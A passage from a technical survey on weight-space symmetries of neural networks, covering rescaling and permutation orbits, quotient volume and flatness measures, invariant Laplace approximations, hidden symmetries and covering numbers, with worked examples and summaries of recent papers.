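Only the pushforward gives the chance of drawing a solution at random. The other two results depend on a measure chosen after merging the copies. The uniform product is also a slice. If a is fixed at 10, b = p/10 runs from 0 to 10, and measuring length along this line again gives 2 in 10,000. So two people who both remove rescaling by keeping one representative per orbit can get results that differ by a factor of five, even if both calculate correctly.

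A slice can still give the right probability if each point is weighted to account for its whole orbit. On the slice a = b, this means replacing the uniform density of 1/10 with 2a·ln(100/a²)/100. At a = 1, the corrected density is 0.092, and multiplying it by the length of 0.01 gives the correct probability, 9.2 in 10,000.

If the weights have no upper limit, the area of the low-loss band is infinite, because the integral of 1/a diverges. If both weights are instead drawn from a standard Gaussian, the probability that they fall in the band is about 27 in 10,000, including the solutions in which both weights are negative.

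### Codimension and volume exponent

The exact solutions have codimension 1 under all three measures. In the square, they form a curve in a two-dimensional space. On the line of products and on the slice, which are both one-dimensional, they are a single point.

They also give the same volume exponent. If the loss is (ab − 1)², a threshold of ε allows ab to differ from 1 by up to √ε. For small ε, the three fractions are about 0.092√ε, 0.02√ε and 0.1√ε, so λ is 1/2 in each case and only the constants differ.

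An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with two weights would have λ = 1, but the direction along the rescaling orbit is flat, which lowers λ by 1/2. In a larger network, each independent scale factor lowers the upper limit on λ by 1/2, so the clothing network's 1,024 scale factors lower it from 334,853 to 334,341, or by 0.15%. Merging the rescaled copies doesn't lower the limit again, because the quotient has 668,682 dimensions and half of that is 334,341.

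The agreement can fail where a unit contributes nothing to the output. Suppose the correct function is f(x) = 0, so a or b must be zero, and the loss is (ab)². The pushforward and the uniform product still give an exponent of 1/2, although the pushforward gains a logarithmic factor. But on the slice a = b, a only has to be below the fourth root of ε, so the exponent is 1/4. The density of that slice is infinite at p = 0, so the slice greatly overstates how common networks close to the zero function are.

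### Choosing a representative

Many calculations need one definite weight vector per orbit, even when no volume is involved. Pal and Rai describe the usual choices with a single formula. Let s be the length of a unit's incoming weight vector, including its bias, and t the length of its outgoing one. Their rule rescales every unit until

s^(1−γ) = t^γ

for some chosen γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 0 makes every incoming length 1, γ = 1 makes every outgoing length 1, and γ = 1/2 makes the two lengths equal, or balanced.

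The table applies these rules to the earlier network with two hidden units, whose output bias is 1. Each unit appears as (incoming weight, bias, outgoing weight).

| Representative | First unit | Second unit | Length of whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1, 3) | (−1, 4, −2) | 6.00 |
| Unit incoming norm | (0.89, −0.45, 6.71) | (−0.24, 0.97, −8.25) | 10.77 |
| Unit outgoing norm | (6, −3, 1) | (−2, 8, −1) | 10.77 |
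| Balanced | (2.32, −1.16, 2.59) | (−0.70, 2.79, −2.87) | 5.56 |

The balanced representative is also the shortest vector on the orbit. Rescaling a unit by c changes its share of the squared length to c²s² + t²/c², which is smallest when cs = t/c. In a deep network the scale factors interact, because the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next, but Laurent and colleagues proved that there is still exactly one minimum. The squared length is a sum of exponentials of the logarithms of the scale factors, so it is a convex function of those logarithms. Laurent and colleagues leave the biases out of the length they minimise, while Pal and Rai's s includes them, so the two methods can pick slightly different representatives.

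The main advantage of unit incoming norm is simplicity, since it takes only one pass through the network, from the first layer to the last. Dong and Cheng (2026) use it as their example of a way to fix the scale in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, because it moves all of a unit's scale into its outgoing weight. The balanced representative takes more computation. Laurent and colleagues needed about ten minutes with a convex solver to find it for a ResNet-18, which has 7,680 scale factors, so they normalised the units instead when they had many networks to process.

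The balanced representative treats a unit's incoming and outgoing weights symmetrically, and it is the point on its orbit with the smallest weight-decay penalty. It also has the highest density on the orbit under a zero-mean Gaussian with the same variance for every weight. The Gaussian argument is weaker for real initialisations, where the variance usually differs between layers.

Measuring volume only on the balanced representatives can still give the wrong probability. In the two-weight network, these representatives form the slice a = b. Measuring on that slice gave 10 in 10,000 where the true probability was 9.2 in 10,000, and 1 in 10,000 where it was 0.18 in 10,000.

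### Rescaling in trained networks

Laurent and colleagues ran the largest experiments on how rescaling affects trained networks. They trained thousands of networks to study the posterior, using the final weights of many independent runs as samples from it.

The paper's smallest example shows both symmetries in a plot of the two outgoing weights of 10,000 trained classifiers, each with two hidden units and nine parameters. In the raw plot, the clusters are smeared and the main one appears twice. Fixing the scale of each unit pulls the scattered points together, and sorting the units then removes the duplicate.

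For the general case, they write the posterior as a mixture over all permutations and scalings of a single reference distribution over networks with sorted units of norm 1. Every permutation has the same mixture weight, because the starting weights within a layer all come from the same distribution and gradient descent acts the same way on reordered networks. The scalings have unequal mixture weights, because the starting distribution and weight decay both vary along an orbit. The formula is best read as a description of this structure, because their proof equates the density of the raw weights with the density of the normalised weights and scales, and omits the volume factor from this change of coordinates. In the two-weight network, that factor is the 1/a that produced ln 100.

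Because the permutations have equal weights, no position in a layer should be special, which can be tested. Laurent and colleagues recorded which channel of the first layer held the largest weight in 750 independently trained image classifiers. The counts were consistent with every channel being equally likely (p = 0.94). The result for the final layer was more doubtful (p = 0.023). Another 750 networks, drawn using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that moves through weight space step by step, failed the same test with p-values around 10^−300, probably because successive samples were still too similar to one another.

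In theory, weight decay should remove the rescaling freedom by itself. A network at an exact minimum of the penalised loss must be at the minimum-norm point of its orbit, because otherwise rescaling could reduce the penalty without changing the network's outputs. To check this, Laurent and colleagues used weight decay to train OptuNets, tiny networks with 392 parameters that classify handwritten digits with 85% to 90% accuracy. After 60 passes through the data, they computed the minimum-norm version of each network and found that every trained network had a larger norm than its minimum-norm version.

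This is probably because the pull towards the minimum is weak. In an OptuNet after five passes, the gradient had an average length of about 1.3, but its component towards the minimum-norm version averaged only 0.002. Random variation between batches of training examples easily hides a force that small. The path to the minimum isn't quite the straight line of falling loss that Laurent and colleagues describe, because it has to follow the curve of the orbit to keep the function the same. In the two-weight network, the midpoint between (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) has a product of 1.125 rather than 1, so a straight path would change the function.

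The result for ResNet-18 is harder to interpret because the network uses batch normalisation, which adjusts a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. The weights of a layer followed by batch normalisation can be made arbitrarily small without changing the network's function, so the minimum is degenerate and gives little information about how far training had progressed.

Removing the copies can also change how good an approximation looks. Laurent and colleagues measured the distance between their sampled posterior and several approximations that take less computation, before and after normalising and sorting the units. For OptuNets, the distance to a Laplace approximation with ten peaks fell from 1.8% to 0.8%. For ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it rose from 0.06% to 0.43%.

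### Whether the members of an ensemble are copies

An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks. If those networks were rescaled or reordered copies of one another, the average would give the same predictions as a single network. This might seem like a real risk, because every solution has so many such copies.

Laurent and colleagues compared networks' predictions instead of their weights to test whether any were copies of each other. For each pair of networks, they computed the mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the two separate predictions. It is zero when the networks give the same probabilities for every image, as exact copies would. Among 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, the values for pairs clustered tightly between about 0.10 and 0.12, so no pair came close to being copies. The same was true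 of ResNet-18s trained on a second, larger set of photographs.

The values for OptuNets varied more, from roughly 0.04 to 0.16, and a fair number of pairs had half the typical value or less. Laurent and colleagues conclude that small networks have a high chance of what they call functional collapse, although even these pairs had values some distance from zero.

The ResNet-18 result means that the low-loss set contains many orbits with different functions, but it can't show how many. A thousand networks would almost never include two copies of the same solution, whether there were a billion different solutions or 10^1000. The number of copies of each solution doesn't affect this, because multiplying every solution by the same factor doesn't make any two runs more likely to find copies of the same one.

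### Sharpness depends on the representative

Many researchers have tried to explain why some trained networks do better than others on new data by looking at how sharply the loss curves around them. A flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, takes up more volume than a sharp one. According to Pal and Rai, Dinh and colleagues challenged this explanation in 2017 by showing that rescaling a ReLU network can change the curvature around it arbitrarily without changing the function it computes.

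In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², for example, the curvature at a solution is zero along the orbit and 2(a² + b²) in the steepest direction.

| Solution (a, b) | Curvature in steepest direction | Width of low-loss band |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0.0141 |
| (2, 0.5) | 8.5 | 0.0097 |
| (10, 0.1) | 200 | 0.0020 |

All three compute f(x) = x. Larger values of a can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp, but rescaling can't make it flatter than it is at the balanced point, where the curvature is 4.

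Rescaling doesn't change the low-loss set. Sharpness describes how wide the band is at one point, and the band gets narrower farther out along the hyperbola. The objection therefore applies to measurements at a single weight vector, but not to the probability of the whole set, which includes both the wide and narrow parts.

### Curvature on the quotient

Two papers from 2026 instead define curvature on the quotient, where all the rescaled copies are one point. In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) defines *quotient flatness* as the trace of the loss's Hessian on the quotient, which is the total curvature over all directions there. Despite the name, a larger value means a sharper minimum.

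The definition needs a metric, a rule for measuring distances between neighbouring points of the quotient, and Miyagawa's theorems hold for any fixed metric. The value is then the same for every copy of a network, but it depends on the metric. Measuring distance along the slice a = 1 gives the solution of the two-weight network a curvature of 2, while the slice a = b gives 4 and the slice a = 10 gives 200. The same kinds of choices gave different volumes earlier.

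Miyagawa's main theorem connects quotient flatness to training. It applies to a network that fits its training data exactly under a squared-error loss. Suppose training uses batches of B examples and a learning rate η, which sets the size of each step. If small displacements from the solution don't grow on average in one step, then

quotient flatness ≤ 2B/η

To see why, let A be the curvature of the loss on a random batch and F the quotient flatness. One step multiplies a displacement by I − ηA, where I is the identity matrix. If the average squared displacement doesn't grow in any direction, then η times the average trace of A² is at most twice the average trace of A. The average trace of A is F, and the average trace of A² is at least F²/B. So ηF²/B ≤ 2F, which gives the bound F ≤ 2B/η. With a batch size of B = 5 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, F can be at most 100.

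A further theorem uses low quotient flatness to bound the error on new data. It assumes that nearly all new inputs lie close to training inputs and that the network is exactly linear near each training input.

The experiments use networks with one hidden layer, four inputs and 25 training examples. Miyagawa tried 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and the 11 that satisfied the stability condition all obeyed the bound. In a second experiment, 28 of 32 networks fitted their data, and all 28 had errors below the predicted limit. These results test the theorems more than they show what happens in realistic training, since the test inputs were all within 0.15 of a training input.

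A larger gap is that the stability condition describes gradient descent on the quotient, with distances measured by the chosen metric, whereas ordinary gradient descent takes its steps in weight space. There, the same learning rate changes the product ab about 50 times as much near (10, 0.1) as near (1, 1). Miyagawa lists other limits, including that the exact formula fails for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

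Dong and Cheng remove the choice of metric by defining the distance between two neighbouring networks as how much their outputs differ on the training inputs. Moving along an orbit doesn't change the outputs, so it has length zero. At points they call *regular*, only directions along the orbit have length zero. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that this distance then gives a proper metric on the quotient.

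With this metric they distinguish two kinds of flatness. A direction is *falsely flat* if the loss stays constant only because the network is moving along its orbit. It is *intrinsically flat* if the loss curves little even after merging the copies. They prove that if the curvature on the quotient is positive in every direction, the network is a strict local minimum apart from its copies, however many flat directions it has in weight space.

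This explains what a zero in the ordinary curvature means, but the metric can't be used to rank solutions by sharpness in the case Miyagawa studies. When a network fits its data exactly, a small move of the parameters raises half the mean squared error by half the mean squared change in the outputs. Dong and Cheng's metric defines the squared length of the move as that same mean squared change. The curvature is therefore exactly 1 in every direction for every such network, and the quotient flatness equals the number of dimensions. The values can still differ for other losses or for networks that don't fit exactly.

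Regular points also require the training set to have at least as many outputs as the quotient has dimensions. Otherwise, some other direction would leave all the outputs unchanged. The clothing network has 600,000 outputs, ten for each of its 60,000 training images, but its quotient has 668,682 dimensions. So even if the definition carried over to deeper networks, the clothing network would have no regular points.

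Dong and Cheng's experiments use units that square their input instead of applying a ReLU, so a symmetric matrix describes the whole function and the quotient is easy to compute. They report that flatness in weight space depended on which of the equivalent weight settings they measured, and that curvature on the quotient better explained how training behaved locally. But these networks have more copies than reordering and rescaling produce. For example, x₁² + x₂² is the sum of squares along any pair of perpendicular axes, so rotating the two units' weight vectors together leaves the function unchanged.

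### Uncertainty estimates that don't depend on scale

Pal and Rai apply the same idea to the Laplace approximation, whose uncertainty estimates change when the network is rescaled. The method requires a prior precision λ (unrelated to the volume exponent), which sets how strongly the prior pulls the weights towards zero. The usual choice is the λ that gives the highest evidence.

In a version of the two-weight network, they derive the result exactly. Let q = a² + b², and let κ be the sum of the squared inputs divided by the noise variance. The best prior precision is then

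λ = (−κq + √(κ²q² + 4κ))/2

With κ = 1, this is 0.41 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1). The method changes its prior 41-fold even though the function is the same at both points.

This happens because rescaling changes the curvature of the loss in a predictable way, but the prior treats all weights alike and doesn't change with it. Pal and Rai prove that if the prior precision transforms in the same way as the curvature, the evidence and the predicted uncertainties are the same for every copy. In practice, one can get this by converting the network to the representative for some γ and then applying the standard method.

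They tested it on a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained on the clothing images used in PyTorch's example. They made 20 copies of the network by rescaling each unit by a random factor, typically between about 1/3 and 3, and applied both methods to every copy.

| Variation among the 20 copies | Standard method | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Largest λ divided by smallest | 4.14 | 1.00 |
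| Range of log evidence | 34,700 nats | under 0.02 nats |
| Largest difference in a predicted probability | 0.26 | about 0.000001 |

The choice of representative still matters. For each γ, the log evidence is the same for all 20 copies, but across the five values of γ that Pal and Rai tried, it ranged from about −59,400 to −47,000 nats. They treat γ as part of the prior and choose it by the evidence too. On this network, the evidence was higher for γ = 0.25 than for the balanced representative.

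Rescaling can reverse a comparison between two models. For classifiers with hidden layers of 64 and 128 units, the log evidence after conversion was 12,400 nats higher for the narrower one. When Pal and Rai rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one slightly, the standard method ranked the wider one higher in all 400 comparisons.

It is less clear how often this causes trouble in practice, because training doesn't produce scales as uneven as these. When Pal and Rai retrained the network from scratch instead of rescaling it, the standard deviation of the log evidence was 884 nats, compared with 8,900 under rescaling. The squared length of the weight vector varied by 4.7 instead of 1,016. Training may therefore stop at a similar place on the orbit each time, even though it doesn't necessarily reach the minimum-norm representative.

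Conversion sometimes helps even without artificial rescaling. On a convolutional network for small photographs, it reduced the calibration error (the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy) from 0.248 to 0.130 and barely changed accuracy. On larger ResNets, where batch normalisation limited the method to the last layer, the trained networks were already close to the converted ones, and conversion hardly improved their predictions.

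Pal and Rai assume that the representative exists for every γ. They have no proof that their algorithm always finds it when γ is not 0, 1/2 or 1, though it did in every run. The method also doesn't apply to whole networks with normalisation layers, which most large modern networks have. Applying it to those would first require working out which rescalings leave the function unchanged.

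## Finding equivalences that permutation and rescaling miss

Even after we merge the reordered and rescaled copies, two points in the quotient can still compute the same function.

In *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, Xie and Smidt (2025) call a transformation of the weights a global symmetry if it preserves the function at every weight vector, and a local symmetry if it does so at a particular one. In singular learning theory, these are usually called *generic* and *non-generic* symmetries. Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights is a generic symmetry. Swapping only their outgoing weights normally changes the function, but it has no effect if the two units have the same incoming weights and bias, so it is non-generic.

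### Symmetries that hold at every weight vector

By the completeness theorem of Deng and colleagues, permutation and rescaling are the only quasianalytic generic symmetries of fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units. (Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a constant below 1 instead of setting them to zero.) The theorem requires every hidden layer to have at least two units or channels, and the set of possible inputs to contain at least a small ball.

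Every quasianalytic map that preserves the network's function combines a reordering of the units with a positive rescaling. The reordering is the same for all weight vectors, but the scale factors can vary between them.

A quasianalytic map's behaviour near one point determines the map everywhere, so a map of this kind that leaves every weight vector in some open region unchanged must leave all weight vectors unchanged.

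The theorem requires more than ordinary smoothness. Suppose a network has one input, which always lies between 0 and 1. A first-layer unit whose incoming weight and bias are both negative then always outputs zero, so its outgoing weight has no effect. We can define a map that changes this outgoing weight only when the incoming weight and bias are both negative, with the change shrinking smoothly to zero at the edge of that region. This map is infinitely smooth and never changes the function, but it is neither a permutation nor a rescaling. The theorem excludes it because it leaves the weights unchanged everywhere else in weight space.

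The theorem also shows which scale factors are independent in other architectures. A convolutional channel has one scale factor, no matter how many image positions it covers. A residual block adds its input to its output, so its output channels must keep the same order and scale as its input channels. Only the channels inside the block can be reordered or rescaled freely.

### When a network has more units than it needs

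The simplest non-generic equivalences occur in networks with more units than their function requires. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Farrugia-Roberts calls a weight vector *reducible* if a unit has a zero incoming or outgoing weight, or if one unit's incoming weight and bias are both equal to, or both the negatives of, another unit's. Sussmann proved in 1992 that a smaller network could compute the same function in exactly these cases.

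The function 3·tanh(x + 1) + 2·tanh(2x − 1) needs two hidden units. A network with exactly two units can represent it in eight ways, which is two orders of the units times four patterns of sign flips. A network with three units can represent it in the following ways.

| Role of the third unit | Example | What can vary | Number of sets | Dimension of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0·tanh(bx + c) | b and c | 24 | 2 |
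| Constant | a·tanh(c), with a·tanh(c) subtracted from the output bias | a and c | 24 | 2 |
| Duplicate | (3 − t)·tanh(x + 1) + t·tanh(x + 1) | t | 24 | 1 |
| Reversed duplicate | (3 + t)·tanh(x + 1) + t·tanh(−x − 1) | t | 24 | 1 |

For a silent or constant unit, the 24 comes from six orders of the three units and four sign patterns for the two working ones. For duplicates, it comes from two choices of which original unit is duplicated, three positions for the remaining unit, and four sign patterns. The eight isolated points have become 96 continuous sets, some of which intersect.

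In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) count only 12 sets for the same problem, six with a silent unit and six with a duplicate. Their units have no biases, and their proof that the list is complete requires an activation function without the sign symmetry of tanh. For a function that needs two units, their formula gives 2 sets with no spare units, 12 with one, 62 with two and 320 with three.

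Two or more spare units can also cancel each other. If they have the same incoming weights and their outgoing weights add up to zero, their combined contribution is zero, even though each unit is active.

All of these sets have zero volume, so random starting weights practically never land in one, but training can still end up there. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks with ten hidden units each on data generated by a fixed network with four, using an activation function that met the conditions of their proof. All 50 reached a loss below 10^−16, and each of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of one of the original four or part of a group whose outgoing weights summed to zero. Thirty-four units were silent, and another 54 formed cancelling pairs.

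The usual way of choosing a representative also fails for reducible networks. An older procedure for tanh networks, which Farrugia-Roberts credits to Rüger and Ossen, fixes the sign of each unit and then sorts the units. It gives different results for 3·tanh(x + 1) and for the same unit split into two duplicates. A slice that sorts and normalises ReLU units has the same problem.

Farrugia-Roberts's algorithm simplifies the network by merging duplicate units, moving constant units into the output bias and setting all the weights of superfluous units to zero, repeating these steps until none applies. Then it standardizes the signs of the weights and sorts the units. Two tanh networks of the same width with one hidden layer compute the same function exactly when the algorithm gives the same result for both.

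ReLU networks can have extra equivalents even when they need every unit. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), reversing the side on which a unit is active changes the output by a linear function. Reversing two units at once can make these linear functions cancel, up to a constant. For example,

3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 6·ReLU(−x + 4) + 1 = 3·ReLU(−2x + 1) + 6·ReLU(x − 4) + 22

for every x. Both sides equal 25 at x = 0 and 28 at x = 5. No reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other, because each unit is active on the opposite side of its kink. The equality depends on the slopes 3 × 2 and 6 × (−1) adding up to zero, so almost any small change in the weights destroys it.

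### One spare unit joins the reordered copies

One spare unit is enough to reorder a layer's units in any way without changing the network's function along the way. Suppose units 1 and 2 compute A and B, and unit 3 contributes nothing to the output.

| Stage | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | spare |
| Move A to unit 3 | spare | B | A |
| Move B to unit 1 | B | spare | A |
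| Move A to unit 2 | B | A | spare |

Each move takes three straight segments in weight space. We copy the incoming weights of the unit being replaced to the spare unit, shift the outgoing weight from the old unit to the spare one, as in the paths of Brea and colleagues, and set the old unit's incoming weights to zero. The whole swap takes nine segments.

Şimşek and colleagues extended this to deep networks. They assume that the smallest network with zero loss has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its hidden units. If its hidden layers have r₁, r₂, … units, it has r₁!·r₂!·… isolated minima. Adding one unit to every hidden layer joins these minima into a single connected set with zero loss. Paths within this set never raise the loss, unlike the earlier paths, because they don't require merging two units needed to compute the function.

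Farrugia-Roberts proved that the functional equivalence class of any reducible tanh network with one hidden layer is connected. If half the units would be enough to compute the function, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two members of the class, however wide the network is. The path can be this short because the spare units allow the roles of all the needed units to be moved at the same time.

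These results limit what one can conclude from the number of separate minima. The moves require only that the units' contributions are summed, so they also work for ReLU. If the clothing classifier had one silent unit in each hidden layer, all of its orderings would lie in one connected set, so merging them would not reduce the number of pieces.

Connected solutions can be hard to find. When Şimşek and colleagues trained networks with five hidden units on data from a four-unit network, only some of 50 runs reached zero loss, whereas all runs did with 45 hidden units.

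### How weight spreads over duplicates

Duplicate neurons can divide their combined contribution in different ways without changing the network's function, but weight decay can favour some divisions over others. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, using a Gaussian prior on the weights, which has the same effect as weight decay. Their exact result is for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, p inputs, one output and no biases.

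Let u be the vector of incoming and outgoing weights of one unit in a minimum-norm solution. A larger network can replace this unit with k copies, where copy i has weights √ρᵢ·u and the shares ρᵢ sum to 1. Copy i contributes ρᵢ times the original output, because √ρᵢ scales both its incoming and outgoing weights. Together the copies reproduce the original unit's output and have the same total squared length. All such splits therefore have the same loss and the same prior density.

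Kobialka and colleagues conclude that the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter (p + 1)/2. The shares of total squared length among k random Gaussian vectors with p + 1 entries each follow the same distribution. With two copies, all splits are equally likely for one input, but for 784 inputs each share would be close to one half, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points.

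I would not rely on that parameter, because exact duplicates have zero volume and the answer depends on which near-duplicates we include.

The parameter is (p + 1)/2 if every copy may deviate from the direction of u by the same angle. Kobialka and colleagues instead define the neighbourhood by a fixed distance, which should make the parameter 1/2. With two copies, the possible pairs (√ρ₁, √ρ₂) form a quarter circle, and a thin band of constant width around it has the same volume for each degree of arc. One copy then has more than 90% of the squared length in 41% of cases, compared with 20% if all splits are equally likely. In a real posterior, the loss determines how far each copy can deviate, so neither rule has to hold exactly.

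Their experiments give more direct evidence that redundancy is common. In samples from the posteriors of networks with one hidden layer, they looked for groups of units whose outgoing weights could change together without changing the predictions on the training data, except by a constant. Such groups became more common as network size increased, and in the larger networks they appeared in nearly every sample.

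### Hidden symmetries in deeper networks

Exact duplicates have zero volume, but other non-generic equivalences fill whole regions of weight space. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term *hidden symmetry* for any equivalence beyond permutation and rescaling. They describe four ways in which one can arise in a deep network:

- **An inactive unit.** The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative. A unit in the next layer whose incoming weights and bias are all negative therefore always outputs zero, and small changes to its weights have no effect.
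- **Two units that are never active together.** If a unit and one in the next layer are never active for the same input, the weight between them has no effect. Either the earlier unit sends zero, or the later one outputs zero whatever it receives.
- **Lost detail.** Earlier layers may produce a complicated pattern that a later ReLU turns into zero. The weights that shaped only that part of the pattern can then change freely.
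- **Outputs confined to a smaller space.** Suppose the outputs h₁ and h₂ of two units satisfy h₁ = 2h₂ whenever a unit in the next layer is active. Raising that unit's weight on h₁ by a small t and lowering its weight on h₂ by 2t cancels out.

Searching for every equivalent of a network is impractical, so Grigsby and colleagues measured the network's functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can change its function. To estimate it, one computes the derivative of the output with respect to every weight at many inputs. These derivatives form a matrix with one row per input and one column per weight, and the functional dimension is the highest rank that any choice of inputs can give.

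The two-unit network from the beginning has a functional dimension of five, the same as the dimension of its quotient. If the first unit's outgoing weight is zero, the functional dimension falls to four, because small changes to that unit's incoming weight and bias no longer affect the network's function, although changes to its outgoing weight still do.

A full functional dimension rules out continuous hidden symmetries near a weight vector, but it doesn't rule out equivalent networks farther away. The network with slopes of 6 and −6 has the full functional dimension of five, but reversing both units gives another network with the same function.

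Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures and counted how many had full functional dimension. The table shows the results for networks with as many inputs as units in each hidden layer.

| Inputs and units per layer | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Most of the deeper networks therefore had hidden symmetries. The true percentages with full functional dimension could be somewhat higher, since testing a finite number of input points can only underestimate the functional dimension. Wider networks were more likely to have full functional dimension only when the input dimension grew with the width. When the input dimension was fixed at five, they were slightly less likely to have it.

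The simplest kind of inactive unit, one whose incoming weights and bias are all negative, explains little of this loss of functional dimension. In networks with three hidden layers of five units, each unit in the second and third hidden layers has a 1 in 64 chance of being inactive for this reason. The chance that at least one of these ten units is inactive in this way is about 15%, but 75% of the networks lacked full functional dimension. With 15 units per layer, the chance is 0.05%, but 34% of the networks lacked full functional dimension.

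In architectures where many networks had full functional dimension, the distribution of functional dimensions had several peaks, separated by about the width of the network. An inactive unit should lower the dimension by twice the width, and a pair of units that are never active together should lower it by one, so neither matches this spacing. Grigsby and colleagues suspect that the cause is lost detail or outputs confined to a smaller space, but they have not confirmed this.

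Extrapolating from these networks to the clothing classifier is risky, because the classifier has only two hidden layers but far more units and inputs. The experiments also used random weights, and training may change how common hidden symmetries are.

### When functional dimension reaches its maximum

Because of rescaling, the functional dimension can be at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. Grigsby and colleagues proved that a region of positive volume has no hidden symmetries if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. The clothing network doesn't meet this condition, because it has 784 inputs and only 512 units per layer.

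Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, need only two inputs and two units in each hidden layer. Under those conditions, there is always an open set of weight vectors whose only equivalents are their reordered and rescaled copies, so the architecture reaches the upper limit. For the clothing network, the maximum is 668,682, the dimension of its quotient. (The covering-number bounds of Deng and colleagues have the same number as their exponent.)

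An open set may still be a tiny part of weight space. For deep networks, it is unknown whether almost all weight vectors with maximal functional dimension have no equivalents outside their orbit.

Grillo and Montúfar also found that a network can have hidden symmetries without having superfluous units. They constructed an open set of weight vectors that have continuous hidden symmetries even though the network couldn't compute the same function with fewer units in any layer. In tanh networks with one hidden layer, by contrast, every extra equivalence comes from a unit that the function doesn't need.

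### Networks that agree only on the training data

The low-loss set depends only on the outputs for the training data, so it can also contain networks that match on that data but differ on other inputs. In the original two-unit network, the units output 5 and 1 at x = 3, and their outgoing weights are 3 and −2. Changing those weights to 2 and 3 leaves the network's output at x = 3 at 14 but changes its output at x = 0 from −7 to 13.

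In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) give a general construction for a layer with more units than there are training inputs. For k training inputs, they choose k units whose outputs on those inputs form an invertible matrix. The other units can then change in any way, because exactly one adjustment to the outgoing weights of the chosen k restores the original outputs. The construction guarantees the same outputs only on the training inputs, so it doesn't conflict with the completeness theorem, which requires the function to stay the same on a whole ball of inputs.

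The construction applies to small batches but not to the clothing network's full training set, because 60,000 images are far more than 512 units. Zhao and colleagues also trained a program to search for symmetries of this kind and report finding some in pretrained transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### Which symmetries give a function more volume

Jesse Hoogland and Liam Carroll, who have written introductions to singular learning theory, argue that generic symmetries matter little for comparing solutions because every solution has them. Non-generic symmetries vary between solutions, so they determine which functions take up more volume.

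In a small ReLU network, for example, the volume exponent λ depends on how many hidden units the target function needs. The network has two hidden units, one input spread evenly between 0 and 1, and seven weights and biases, all confined to a bounded region. The loss is the average squared difference from the target.

| Target function | Units needed | λ | Volume shrinks by, when ε falls 100-fold |
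|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1/2 | 10 |
| One kink, flat on one side | 1 | 3/2 | 1,000 |
| Two kinks | 2 | 5/2 | 100,000 |

For the constant target, both hidden units can be inactive, and only the output bias has to match the target. For a target with one kink, one unit can be inactive, and the low-loss set restricts three quantities (the position of the kink, the change in slope and the overall height). The two scale factors lower λ from 7/2 to 5/2 for every target. All the remaining differences in λ come from inactive units, which are non-generic.

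The same comparison shows a larger difference for the clothing network. If a solution doesn't need one first-layer unit, that unit can be inactive for every image, leaving all 1,297 of its weights and biases free to vary. Rescaling already accounts for one of these dimensions, so the other 1,296 lower the upper limit on λ by a further 648, more than the 512 from all 1,024 scale factors together.

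The completeness theorem supports the first half of Hoogland and Carroll's argument, at least for ReLU networks. It allows only two generic symmetries, permutation and rescaling. Permutation leaves the exponent unchanged, and rescaling lowers it by the same amount for all solutions in which every unit contributes.

Their argument is weaker for volumes at a fixed loss threshold. In the earlier two-weight network, the targets ab = 1 and ab = 50 have the same rescaling symmetry and the same exponent, but ab = 1 has over six times as much volume because more of its orbit lies inside the square. A generic symmetry can therefore give some functions more volume than others when their orbits cover different amounts of the starting distribution.

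Grillo and Montúfar's construction shows that a function computed by a deep network can have extra continuous symmetries with no units to spare. So non-generic symmetries don't always favour simpler functions there, if simplicity means needing fewer units, though they do for the three targets in the table. Grigsby and colleagues suggest a different connection, that networks with lower functional dimension compute less complex functions and are more likely to do well on new data. Testing this would require tracking functional dimension through training, which they left for future work.

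## Counting functions instead of weight vectors

Any size measured in weight space depends on both how many functions there are and how many weight vectors compute each one. A covering number depends only on the functions. It is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the set has outputs within a chosen tolerance of one of them on every allowed input.

The distance between functions f and g is the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all allowed inputs x. A ball of radius ε around g contains every function within distance ε of g. (Earlier, ε was a loss threshold.) The *covering number* of a set of functions is the smallest number of such balls, each centred on a member of the set, that together contain the whole set. The set of functions a ReLU network can compute has a finite covering number if both the weights and the inputs are bounded.

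The network f(x) = abx shows how counting functions differs from measuring volume in weight space. Let a and b lie between 0 and 10 and x between 0 and 1. The product p = ab determines the function, and two functions with products p and p′ differ most at x = 1, by |p − p′|. With ε = 0.01, each ball covers an interval of products of length 0.02, so covering all products from 0 to 100 takes 5,000 balls. The functions with products within 0.01 of 1 and those within 0.01 of 50 each take one ball, but the first group has more than six times the area of the second in weight space.

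### From a grid of weights to a grid of functions

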